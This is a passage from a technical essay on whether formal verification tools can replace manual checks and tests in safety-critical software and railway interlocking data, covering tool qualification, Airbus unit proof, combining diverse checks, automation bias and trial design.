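Between 2014 and 2016, the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa did a study for NASA on whether tools like Kind 2 could meet DO-330. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) interprets the guidance for existing tools and works through examples. It also examines whether a project could qualify the proof checker instead of the model checker.

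This second approach would reduce the work considerably. A new version of Kind 2 could use a different search method without a new qualification, as long as its proofs still passed the same checker. But the qualification would cover only what the checker checks, so the project would still need evidence that the tool had read the right file, that the translation was correct and that the proof contained no "trust" gaps.

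NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* calls the qualification of Kind 2 "simulated" and notes that formal tools had rarely gone through the process. The results are therefore a worked example for regulators and developers, not an approval. Cofer notes that a tool receives certification credit only within a particular project that needs approval. A companion study simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, another model checker, and CodeHawk, which analyses programs without running them. Its *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* also covers ways to reduce risk when several formal tools are used in a chain, since a fault in one can corrupt the results of the next.

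### Does qualification show that a tool is right?

Critics of qualification can fairly say that it shows careful work but does not show that the tool is free of faults. DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, requires the underlying method to be sound. Cofer explains that this requirement does not extend to the tool, and that the usual evidence of the method's soundness is a peer-reviewed paper. A developer could implement a sound method incorrectly and still pass the TQL-5 tests if none of them triggered the fault. Cofer saw a clear mismatch between the evidence qualification requires and the right way to establish confidence in a formal tool.

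Defenders can point out that human checkers are not perfect either. According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools, provided that they were at least as dependable as the manual processes they replaced. That standard is reasonable, but two methods with the same average miss rate can carry different risks, because a tool's faults can spread further than a person's. If a tool misreads one unusual way of writing data, it will do so at every station that writes data that way, whereas a tired checker may miss the problem at one station and catch it at the next.

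Qualification also deals with mistakes that a proof checker cannot detect. An engineer may run an old version of the tool, choose the wrong setting or apply the tool to a type of data it does not support. A proof can also be correct in every step but apply to an outdated file. Requiring manuals and a justification for the version used helps to prevent these mistakes.

Cofer worried that regulators might respond by asking much more of formal tools than of other verification tools, which would discourage their use. The ordinary requirements seem adequate for an advisory tool, or for one whose results a tester will check anyway. When the tool is the only check left for a dangerous class of errors, the supplier should add independently checked proofs and a second translation, because tests of the tool alone are too small a sample.

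The supplier should also test these safeguards by breaking a copy of the tool. An engineer could swap "and" for "or" in the translator, delete one of the statements the tool should prove, and make the solver always answer "unsatisfiable". The second translation should reveal the swapped word, the count of statements should reveal the deletion, and the proof checker should reject the solver's answers. If any of these faults still produces a clean report, the tool can miss an error, and the supplier should keep the manual check until it has fixed the problem.

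## What tests and manual checks do that a proof does not

Even a tool that never misses an error within its scope fulfils only the stated purpose of the check it replaces. Someone who tests or reviews a station's points data to confirm that points cannot move under a train also learns other things about the interlocking. Under premise 5, if the supplier drops the check, other work must still provide whatever was useful in that knowledge. These side benefits will not appear in a test plan that lists only the purpose of each test, so the supplier has to identify them.

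### What else a test or review achieves

At the simplest level, a test also gives evidence that the system works at all. An interlocking that kept every signal red and never moved its points would satisfy most safety properties, because it would never authorise a train to move. A tester who requests a route and gets no green signal finds this fault immediately. The fault also matters for safety, because staff may have to move trains on verbal instructions, without the interlocking's protection, until someone fixes it.

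Tests can also reveal requirements that nobody wrote. A tester who simulates a train reversing in a siding may see a signal behave oddly and discover that the specification doesn't cover the move. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the use of proof at two aircraft manufacturers and observe that errors in fielded systems tend to lie in the requirements rather than the code. A proof takes the requirements as given. Writing them in a formal language exposes some gaps, because the writer has to answer questions that would otherwise wait until coding, but only in situations the writer has thought of.

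A test runs the compiled program on a processor, whereas most proofs about software concern the source code, which can differ from the compiled program. *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a manual from the tool vendor AdaCore, gives an example in which a single source code statement that copies part of an array becomes a loop in the compiled program. For the most critical aircraft software, developers have to identify and verify any code the compiler has added.

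Tests on real equipment also find faults in the equipment. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain that a new aircraft often has new flight control computers, developed almost from scratch alongside the software, and that software tests help to find defects in these computers. They treat this as a reason to limit how many tests a proof replaces. This reason is weaker for an SSI interlocking because the core software is the same at every station, although each station still has its own wiring.

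A reviewer may notice something that no rule mentions, such as a signal name that belongs to another platform, or a layout that caused trouble elsewhere. Nobody can turn such observations into properties in advance. Relying heavily on them would be a mistake, since the checker and the tester at Milton Keynes both missed a basic error. Still, a supplier's records of its checkers' findings should include anything outside their checklist.

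If a supplier still checked a few stations fully by hand each year, its staff would also stay in practice, and it would continue to learn what the tool misses.

### Why structural coverage cannot measure a proof

Aviation rules require developers to look for some of these things. Under DO-178C, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the program the tests ran, which is called structural coverage. The coverage requirement is stricter for more critical software. The least strict version requires each statement to run at least once. Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

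For example, a program might move a set of points only if track sections 1 and 2 are both clear. Three tests are enough for MC/DC: both sections clear, only section 1 clear, and only section 2 clear. The points move only in the first test, which shows that each section affects the decision.

According to an FAA research report, structural coverage measures how complete the requirements-based tests are and helps to show that the software has no unintended functions. For example, the points program might contain an extra branch that turns off an alarm lamp when someone turns a maintenance key. If no requirement mentions the key, no test written from the requirements will run the branch, and the coverage report will list it. An engineer then has to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code is dead (there by mistake and unable to run) or deactivated (deliberately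 left unused by the developers).

A proof gives no such warning, because it applies to every path through the code however little the property requires. A proof that the points never move under a train also holds for the branch with the alarm lamp, because that branch does not move any points. A proof's "coverage" would therefore be 100% even for one trivial property, so coverage cannot show whether engineers have written enough properties. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues therefore call test coverage measures "not meaningful" for judging whether a formal analysis is sufficient. They belonged to the group that drafted DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C.

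### The four aims that replace it

For work that relies on proof, DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four aims. *Formalise to automate*, an Airbus paper by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, includes a small function that helps explain them. The function reports on a data transfer that the hardware carries out by itself. It reads a status register once and checks two bits, the busy bit and the error bit. It returns "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if only the error bit is set, and "finished" if neither is set.

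Developers have to verify every requirement completely and justify every assumption behind the proofs. A proof about this function depends on the assumption that the two bits are where the design places them. If the designer misread the hardware's data sheet, the code and the formal requirement could both refer to the wrong bit, and the proof would still succeed. To catch this mistake, someone has to compare the design with the data sheet, or run a real transfer and check what the function returns.

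The set of requirements must also be complete, in DO-333's narrow sense that it specifies the output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. The two bits have four combinations. The "busy" case covers two, and the "error" and "finished" cases cover one each, with no gaps or overlaps. Software can check this, and would report a gap if the designer had forgotten the "finished" case. It would not report that a stuck transfer will return "busy" forever, or that the requirements should perhaps have included a time limit.

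Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements, so a manual review has to look for the rest. In the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a team that cannot show completeness must use structural coverage analysis after all. Only tests produce structural coverage, so the team would have to bring tests back.

Another aim is to show that the program has no unintended data flow, meaning that no output depends on an input it should not. This check would expose the branch with the alarm lamp, because the lamp depends on a key that is not in the design. Software can compare the data flows in the code with those in the design, but engineers first have to write down the flows they intended.

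Finally, developers have to find extraneous code, meaning code that they cannot trace to a requirement. The work on completeness and data flow gives some confidence about code that can run. People still have to find code that can never run, and DO-333 requires "review or analysis (other than formal)" for this. Moy and Ledinot explain that, according to computability theory, any practical tool will miss some of this code unless it raises so many false alarms that it is useless. Testing avoids the problem by listing all the code that did not run and leaving a person to investigate it.

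A signalling supplier's data for a station might still contain commands for a siding that the railway removed years ago. A tool that checks safety properties would not report these commands if they broke no safety rule, but a person comparing the data with the current track plan might notice them. If the supplier drops this manual check, it needs another way to find data that corresponds to nothing on the plan.

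*DO-333 Case Studies*, which NASA commissioned from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012, shows what evidence for aviation might look like. The report applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to one example, a flight guidance system with two channels. Abstract interpretation calculates with safe estimates, such as ranges of possible values, instead of exact values. NASA states that the material does not represent a complete certification effort. The report can help a developer decide what evidence to produce, but it does not record what happened after a real project dropped its tests.

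### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus has used a technique called unit proof industrially since 2002. With the agreement of the certification authorities, unit proof replaced some of the tests for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

In a unit test, an engineer runs a single function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the function's low-level requirements, which describe in detail what it must do. For a unit proof, an engineer writes these requirements in a formal language during detailed design, stating which data the function uses and what must be true before and after it runs. An engineer then writes the function in the programming language C and sets up the proof. A proof tool works out the data and control flows from the code, and the engineer compares them with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code meets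 its requirements, and the engineer analyses the results.

Moy and Ledinot explain how Airbus meets the four aims. Airbus proves each requirement and verifies every assumption. The tool checks that the requirements specify a behaviour for all possible inputs, and people then check that the requirements give the value of each output under each condition. Airbus compares data flows to check for unintended dependencies. Someone also independently reviews the source code by hand, specifically to find unreachable code.

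A proof about C code is useful only if the compiled program behaves the same way. Airbus therefore also analyses the compiled code, including the effects of the compiler's settings, to check that what it proved still holds. It later adopted CompCert, a compiler whose developers have formally verified that it preserves the meaning of a program. According to Brahmi and colleagues, this avoids the work usually done for Level A software to trace compiled code back to its source.

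The program must also avoid operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array. Souyris and colleagues warn that such an operation could invalidate a proof about a function's results. Airbus has to rule them out with another tool or by human analysis.

Even with this extra work, Airbus found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it made maintenance easier.

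#### The tests that remained

Airbus kept its integration tests, which run many functions together. It used ordinary language to write the high-level requirements for the software as a whole, so there was no formal statement to prove. The integration tests also cover timing and properties of the hardware.

Unit proof cannot replace these tests because it examines each function separately, with stand-ins for the functions it calls. Souyris and colleagues point out that it therefore misses errors that arise when the designer of one function misunderstands what another provides. For example, the status function returns 0 for "finished" and 1 for "busy". If the designer of another function thought that 1 meant "finished", that function might use the data before the transfer was complete. Both functions could still satisfy their own requirements, and both proofs would succeed. Aviation rules already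 address this danger by requiring integration tests to exercise every case where one module passes data to another or influences what it does.

When Souyris and colleagues wrote their paper, Airbus was developing "integration proof" to cover groups of functions that call one another. They did not expect it to cover the whole program, and they expected the standard would always require tests on real hardware.

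#### Later results

Brahmi and colleagues describe a process in which engineers either prove or test each function. On two medium-sized projects, they could prove about 90% of the implementation, and about 90% of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied loop invariants. Airbus had not reached its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but the team was confident of a 50% gain.

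The newest figures come from a 2020 talk by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*. By then, Airbus had made the process mandatory for its new in-house avionics products. The first three products contained 3,315 C functions. Engineers had proved 98.5% of them and tested the remaining 50 or so. Only 75 functions needed a person to help finish a proof. The products also contained 230 assembly routines, which unit proof cannot handle, so proof covered about 92% of the C functions and assembly routines combined.

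This is strong evidence that proof can replace unit tests on a large scale. It is weaker evidence on premise 5, because the figures measure how much Airbus could prove, not how many errors later tests found in functions it had already proved.

According to the two Airbus reports, testers in the old process worked out the expected results by hand from informal requirements. This gave each requirement a second reader. In the new process, software generates the pass criteria from the formal requirements, even for functions that engineers still test. If a formal requirement is wrong, the proof and the unit test will both accept code that matches it. Engineers then have to find the mistake by reviewing the low-level requirements against the high-level ones or by running an integration test.

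The talk also reports that engineers sometimes wrote the code before the formal requirements. The requirements may then simply describe what the code does, including its mistakes, and the proof will succeed anyway. Airbus responded with stricter process checks and better review checklists. Engineers also sometimes split the software into too many functions. This could make proofs easier, but it adds connections between functions, which unit proof does not examine.

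Where Airbus used unit proof, it dropped both the unit tests and the review of source code against low-level requirements. Other tools replaced much of the remaining reading, and Brahmi and colleagues say that code and design reviews are now mostly limited to analysing the tools' warnings. A reviewer who reads only warnings is unlikely to notice a problem that no tool looks for. Airbus trains every developer in the new process for 12 days, and some still practise testing on the remaining unit tests, but neither replaces an experienced person's open-ended reading of the code.

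### Combining proof and tests in one function

Airbus verifies each function either entirely by proof or entirely by tests, partly because the two have no common measure of structural coverage. *Verification Coverage for Combining Test and Proof*, by Le, Correnson and colleagues, illustrates the inconvenience with a C function that converts one signal value into another and has 12 specifications. The prover could not prove one of them because of the function's floating-point arithmetic. Under existing practice, an engineer would have to finish that proof by hand or discard the other proofs and test the whole function with at least ten test cases.

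Le and colleagues propose a measure of completeness that works for both proofs and tests. They alter one piece of the code at a time and see which specifications fail. When they changed a line that returned the error code −6 so that it returned 0, the specification for that error failed, so the line was connected to it. When they deleted a line that set the output value, the same specification still held, so that line was not connected to it. By this measure, verification is complete when engineers have verified every specification and connected every piece of code to at least one of them. Engineers can keep the successful proofs and add only the tests needed for the rest.

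This is a promising way to drop some tests of a function and keep others, and it can reveal code that no specification explains. But because it starts from the code, it cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down or implemented. A supplier that used it on a station's data would still need someone to look for missing rules.

### Robustness analysis at Dassault

Dassault-Aviation used proof for a different purpose in experiments that began in 2004. Its engineers wanted to show that the flight control software of Falcon business jets was robust, meaning it would keep working correctly despite abnormal inputs. Software generates the C code from a graphical model, and a typical unit for analysis has about 50,000 lines. The model contains a few hundred assertions, which are conditions that must hold for both normal and abnormal inputs. Most require a value to stay within a range.

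The verification uses two analysis programs. Abstract interpretation starts from the possible range of each input and calculates the possible range of results at each step. This proves about 85% of the assertions and also checks for errors such as numbers too large for the computer to store. Theorem provers handle the remaining assertions.

Before the analysis was automated, control engineers spent an estimated one person-month on each release of the model, checking design rules and analysing the assertions by hand. Setting up the automated analysis also takes about a person-month, so it saves no effort on a single release. After that, the model's verifiers can rerun it themselves until the algorithms change substantially enough to require expert help. Moy and Ledinot estimate that this saves about one person-month per release.

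The Dassault work is weaker evidence for replacing tests than the Airbus work. The use was experimental, and Dassault had never established this kind of robustness by testing. It had decided that tests of what happened when an internal assertion failed would be costly to design and inconclusive, so the tool automated a human analysis instead. The case is more useful to a supplier that wants to replace a manual check of data, although the time saved does not show whether the tool found more errors than the engineers did. People at Dassault still check that the list of assertions is complete.

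### What a proof can replace, shrink or not touch

The table applies these results to aircraft software and interlockings, on the assumption that the supplier has already dealt with the other premises, including the tool's reliability.

| Activity | Effect of a successful proof | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of a function's results | Can replace them | Justify the assumptions, review the formal requirements and confirm that the compiled code preserves the result |
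| Review of code against low-level requirements | Can replace it | Look for code that can never run |
| Manual analysis of value ranges | Can replace most of it | Review the list of conditions to prove |
| Manual check of site data against a signalling rule | Can replace it where a property fully expresses the rule | Check the track plan and judge any exceptions |
| Structural coverage analysis | Makes it unnecessary for proved functions if the team meets the four DO-333 aims | Measure coverage for functions that they still test |
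| Review of requirements for completeness | Can shrink it by finding gaps between specified cases | Look for situations that nobody specified |
| Search for unintended functions | Can shrink it by checking data flows | Write down the intended flows and investigate differences |
| Integration tests | Can shrink them slightly by settling some details earlier | Test how functions work together |
| Tests that the system responds to commands | Does not touch them if the proof covers only safety properties | Request routes and confirm that signals and points respond |
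| Tests of hardware and wiring | Does not touch them | Run the system on the real equipment |
| Open-ended reading by an experienced reviewer | Does not touch it | Keep time for it and record what it finds |

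## What is lost when one of two checks is removed

When a supplier drops a manual check and relies on a tool, the extra errors that reach service are those that the tool misses and people would have caught. How many there are depends on the last factor in this formula:

errors left = errors present × chance that the tool misses an error × chance that people miss it too, given that the tool did

Dropping the manual check sets the last factor to 1. The earlier example with 100 errors assumed that people miss 10% of the errors the tool misses and 10% of those it catches. In practice, people may miss a much larger share of the errors the tool misses, or a smaller one.

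Suppose that a supplier's designs contain 1,000 errors of kinds the tool can check. The tool misses 10 of them and people miss 100.

| Of the tool's 10 misses, people also miss | Errors left with both checks | Errors removed by adding the tool to manual checks | Extra errors if the supplier then drops the manual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 (no link between the misses) | 1 | 99 | 9 |
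| 5 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

If the tool and the manual checks tend to miss the same errors, the tool added less protection in its advisory role than it seemed to, and less protection is lost by dropping the manual checks. The tool alone leaves 10 errors in every row, so the overlap affects how much protection the supplier gives up, but not whether the tool is good enough to work alone.

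The overlap depends on why the tool missed the error. If the tool and the person checking both work from the same wrong track plan, both will probably miss the resulting error. If the tool skipped a command because of an odd character in the file, a person reading that file is as likely as usual to notice the mistake. Ordinary project records cannot show the overlap, because nobody knows about an error that both missed until it turns up later.

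### Why checks miss the same errors

Two people can work separately and still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) define the "difficulty" of each possible error for each check as the chance that the check misses it.

Suppose a checker misses 10% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, and half the errors are hard. The checker misses 30% overall. If a second, equally good checker repeats the work, multiplying 30% by 30% suggests that 9% of errors will remain. In fact the two miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. In general:

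chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for one check to find tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and the two checks together then miss fewer errors than the product of their separate miss rates would suggest. The covariance can be negative only if the two checks are different.

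Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists trained computer science students either to check signalling code by reading it or to test it. Each student then examined two simulated programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds found at real signalling contractors. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers. The last column below is calculated from the miss rates for each fault and assumes that a checker and a tester miss any particular fault independently.

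| Planted faults | Missed by a checker | Missed by a tester | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 involving sub-routes | 70% | 29% | 21% |
| 12 others | 33% | 55% | 18% |
| All 16 | 43% | 48% | 19% |

One checker and one tester made the best pair, since two checkers would have missed 24% of all the faults and two testers 31%. Dropping either would have more than doubled the number of faults left undetected. For sub-route faults, though, dropping the checker would have raised the share missed from 21% to 29%, while dropping the tester would have raised it to 70%. A supplier should therefore compare the checks for each class of error, not only on average, before deciding which to drop.

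The experiment used students, who looked for a small number of faults, all of which either method could have found. Both methods relied on people, so the experiment does not show how far the faults found by a proof tool and a human checker overlap. A supplier could find out by planting errors that the tool is known to miss and counting how many its checkers find. It should also consider how much harm each error could do. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can find many faults and barely improve reliability if those faults seldom cause failures.

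### When a second line of evidence lowers confidence

An assessor who has both a proof and test results must decide how much confidence each adds. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) separates "alternative" arguments, which each support the whole claim, from "complementary" ones, which each cover part of it. Tests and formal verification of the same behaviour are alternatives, so the claim keeps some support if one is removed. A proof about the points and a test of their wiring are complementary, so removing either leaves part of the claim unsupported.

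Multiplying the confidence in every claim, as in the earlier calculation with six premises, can hide the value of alternative evidence and give a more thorough case a lower score. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes an extra step in the argument to give credit for two pieces of evidence that rely on different mechanisms.

The credit given for using two checks should depend on whether the same mistake could undermine both. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a "two-legged" argument, in which two lines of evidence, a run of tests without a failure and a successful formal verification, support the claim that a system fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The tests are misleading if the oracle, the means of judging whether each result is correct, is wrong. The verification is misleading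 if the specification is wrong. One misunderstanding of the requirements could make both the oracle and the specification wrong.

In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would give a far too optimistic 1.4%. In another example, a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone 7.4%, and both together 6.2%. Someone with those beliefs would lose little by dropping the verification, but dropping the tests would almost double their doubt.

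A successful verification can even reduce confidence when it is added to successful tests. In a third example, the assessor starts 80% confident. Success in 10,006 tests would raise this to 99.96%, and a successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so the doubt is 3.3% instead of the 0.04% left by the tests alone.

This happens because the successful verification makes the imagined assessor more doubtful of the specification. The assessor believes that only about one system in 100 would be faultless even with a correct specification, and that the verifier would almost never pass a faulty one. If the specification is right, the chance of a pass is therefore below 1%. Littlewood and Wright also cautiously assume that any system passes when the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04%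 to 3.7%, and a system built to a wrong specification is probably unsafe in this example.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of these beliefs, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in practice. The effect would be a poor reason to ignore a successful proof, but it suggests that a surprisingly clean report is worth checking. If a supplier's data usually contains several violations on the first run and the data for one large station contains none, an engineer should check that the tool read the right file and that the properties refer to signals that exist.

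In another example, 19,921 tests without a failure on their own raise confidence from 59% to 71%. If a successful verification has already raised confidence to 67%, the same tests add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The value of a test therefore depends on what the assessor already believes, and a supplier that calls its tests redundant should state those beliefs so that others can challenge them.

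### A check that may be perfect

Multiplying failure rates is sometimes justified. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, start from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. If both could fail on some demands, multiplying their failure rates would be wrong, because a demand that is difficult for one may also be difficult for the other.

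The simpler channel allows a different kind of claim, that it is perfect, meaning it will never fail in a critical way. Let *p*A be the chance that the main channel fails on a given demand and *p*B the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the main one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so knowing it would not change the chance that the main channel fails on this demand. The chance of system failure is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B.

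In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and a misunderstood requirement could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability *C* of a shared cause, which gives a bound of about *C* + *p*A × *p*B. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, *p*A at 10⁻³ and *p*B at 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from the shared cause, so a perfect second channel could only halve the bound.

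Littlewood and Povyakalo later addressed the assessors' uncertainty about the two numbers in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Their rule is to multiply the claimed failure rates and add the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that *p*B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% sure that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸.

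#### From running systems to design checks

The results of Littlewood and Wright and of Littlewood and Rushby are about channels that act together every time a reactor needs protection. A verification tool is used before the railway opens, so if the tool and the checker both miss an error, neither can later stop the points moving under a train. The results therefore need care when applied to design checks, which the 2000 model of difficulty was built for.

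To adapt the reasoning about perfection, we can call a tool perfect for a class of errors if it never misses one. The expected number of errors left is then at most the number present, multiplied by the chance that people miss an error and the chance that the tool is imperfect. With 100 errors, a 10% miss rate for people and a 1% chance that the tool is imperfect, removing the manual check raises this upper bound from 0.1 errors to 1.

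With the tool alone, that average combines a 99% chance that no error gets through with a 1% chance that as many as 100 do, perhaps spread over many stations. With people still checking, the bad case is about 10 errors. A supplier that drops the manual check therefore has to consider how it would cope with the bad case, as well as how likely it is.

The adapted bound has two further conditions. The causes of people's misses must be unrelated to the tool's faults, so a shared track plan or a misread standard has to be counted in *C*. People must also check as carefully as they would without the tool. This condition is needed because a checker might take less care when a tool is also checking, whereas adding a second protection system to a reactor does not make the main one less reliable.

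### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If a supplier drops a manual check, testing the finished system cannot practically show that it is still safe when the required failure rate is very low. Showing a failure rate below *p* with 99% confidence takes about 4.6/*p* tests, provided the tests represent real use and none fails. For a rate of one in 1,000, that is about 4,600 tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider this kind of evidence feasible down to about one in 10,000, which takes about 46,000 tests. For 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the demanding end of SIL 4, the same calculation gives 4.6 billion hours of testing, or about 525,000 years.

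Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would run for 114 years before one of them failed.

Testing still takes too long when testers correct faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to estimate that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Fast simulation helps only if the real system rarely receives inputs. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough, but an interlocking reads its inputs continuously.

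Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this allows far more simulated testing, but point out that doubts about the simulator and the oracle then limit what the tests can show. They reject any fixed numerical limit for all systems, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Such figures would help to estimate the chance that a tool misses an error.

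According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but warns that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Signalling testers usually choose their cases deliberately instead of sampling from normal operation, so their results never supported failure rates like these. A supplier that drops some of those tests loses a chance to find particular errors, so it should judge the tests by the errors they find.

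### Whether people check as carefully beside a tool

The calculations for advisory use assume that people check as well when they can see a tool's results. Experiments in breast screening give reason to doubt this. Computer-aided detection software marks places on an X-ray that may show cancer. A British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases found that the marks had no significant effect on readers' average performance, but the cases included few cancers that the software had missed.

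Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied those misses in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. They gave 20 readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of these by marking the wrong place or nothing. The readers did so badly that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks.

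| Cancers | Found by readers who saw the marks | Found by readers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked (9) | 21% | 46% |

The difference for correctly marked cancers could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences were statistically significant. Readers without the marks found 90% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly and about 57% of those it had missed, so the software's misses were harder for people too. Readers who saw the marks missed even more of these cancers, finding only about 39%. In the formula at the start of this section, the chance that people miss an error that the tool missed would rise from 43% to 61%.

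Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on an X-ray. With those six excluded, readers found 54% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 33% with it.

The researchers had told readers to look at the X-rays before the marks, but this did not prevent the effect. Readers may have paid less attention to cases without marks. Alberdi and colleagues also suspect that some readers noticed something doubtful and then took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Some readers did not realise how poorly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although the proportion had roughly doubled.

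The experiment has important limits. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Half the cases were cancers, far more than in normal screening, and the readers had learned to trust the software when it was more accurate, so the effect may be smaller in routine use.

Alberdi and colleagues compare their results with laboratory studies by Skitka, in which students did simulated aviation monitoring tasks with a computer aid. The students sometimes failed to act on an event because the aid had not reported it. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own checking. In a later study, reported by Inside Precision Medicine, researchers in Germany and the Netherlands tested radiologists with different levels of experience and found that AI suggestions can cause automation bias and make mammogram readings less accurate.

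None of these experiments involved engineers reviewing designs. A signalling checker compares data with written rules and can usually find a definite answer about a doubtful item, so there is less room for false reassurance than with a faint shadow on an X-ray. But if designers have already corrected everything the tool reported, checkers may work through several stations without finding an error, which gives them good reason to trust the tool and read less closely. They would probably become less careful, but these studies cannot show by how much.

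If the loss is large, advisory use protects the railway less than one would expect from the review plan. Removing the manual check then takes away less protection, but it can still take away a lot. The readers who saw the software's marks found 39% of the cancers it had missed, and nobody would have found those cancers without them.

### Keeping the manual check effective

The most direct remedy is for checkers to record their findings before they see the tool's report. Since an instruction was not enough in the mammography experiment, the project should withhold the report until the checker has signed off the review. The checker will still know that a tool is in use, so some effect may remain. Withholding the report also takes more of people's time if the tool and the checker examine the same uncorrected data, because the checker will spend time finding many errors that the tool also finds.

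That duplication lets a supplier estimate how many errors both checks missed. Suppose the tool finds 90 errors, people find 80, and 76 errors are found by both. The tool found 95% of the errors that people found. If it also found 95% of all errors, there were about 95 in total. Together the tool and people found 94, which leaves about one. But if the errors that are hard for the tool to find are also hard for people, the true number left is higher, so a supplier should treat this estimate as optimistic.

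Warnings are a cheaper way to reduce over-reliance on a tool. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports experiments in which telling people about the software's drawbacks had no effect, but a stronger warning with instructions reduced over-reliance. The stronger warning also helped when targets were rarer. In signalling, it would make sense to give checkers a specific list of what the tool cannot detect, so that they know where to look.

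A project can also plant errors in a copy of the data to measure how well people are checking and give them a reason to stay alert. The planted errors should include some that the tool misses, or they will only test whether people read the tool's report. Someone must make sure that the altered copy can never reach the site.

A supplier would need about 200 planted errors before introducing the tool and another 200 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in people's miss rate from 10% to 20%. A dozen would reveal only a very large rise. Suppliers could reach a useful number sooner by pooling results from several projects, provided that the planted errors resemble mistakes designers make.

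A supplier that has dropped a manual check but still fully checks a few stations each year should choose them at random after the designers have finished, so that nobody prepares those stations more carefully. If the tool misses an error at one station in 50, people find 90% of those errors, and the supplier fully checks five stations a year, the supplier would find such an error about once every 11 years. If people find only half of the errors the tool misses, that becomes once every 20 years. These checks can therefore reveal a fault that affects many stations, but they are slow to reveal a rare one, and they protect only the stations checked.

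## Trials and past projects that dropped tests

A supplier that wants to drop a manual check should run a trial while people are still doing the check, since afterwards few people will be looking for errors the tool misses. The trial has to show how often the tool misses relevant errors, and it should also show whether the tool and the remaining checks together let through more errors than the old checks did. Galloway and Paige's *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards* provides a template for arguing that proof can safely replace testing, and a trial can supply evidence for such an argument.

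Before the trial starts, the supplier should decide what counts as a miss and how many misses it will accept. If it decides afterwards, it can choose a limit that the tool has already met. The supplier should also keep the tool and the properties it checks fixed, since results from one version are weaker evidence about the next.

### How many errors the tool has to find

A tool that missed 1% of errors would have just under a 5% chance of finding all of 299 randomly chosen errors. A tool that does find 299 out of 299 representative errors has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of errors needed is three divided by the miss rate, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. To allow one miss and still show a rate below 1%, the supplier needs 473 errors.

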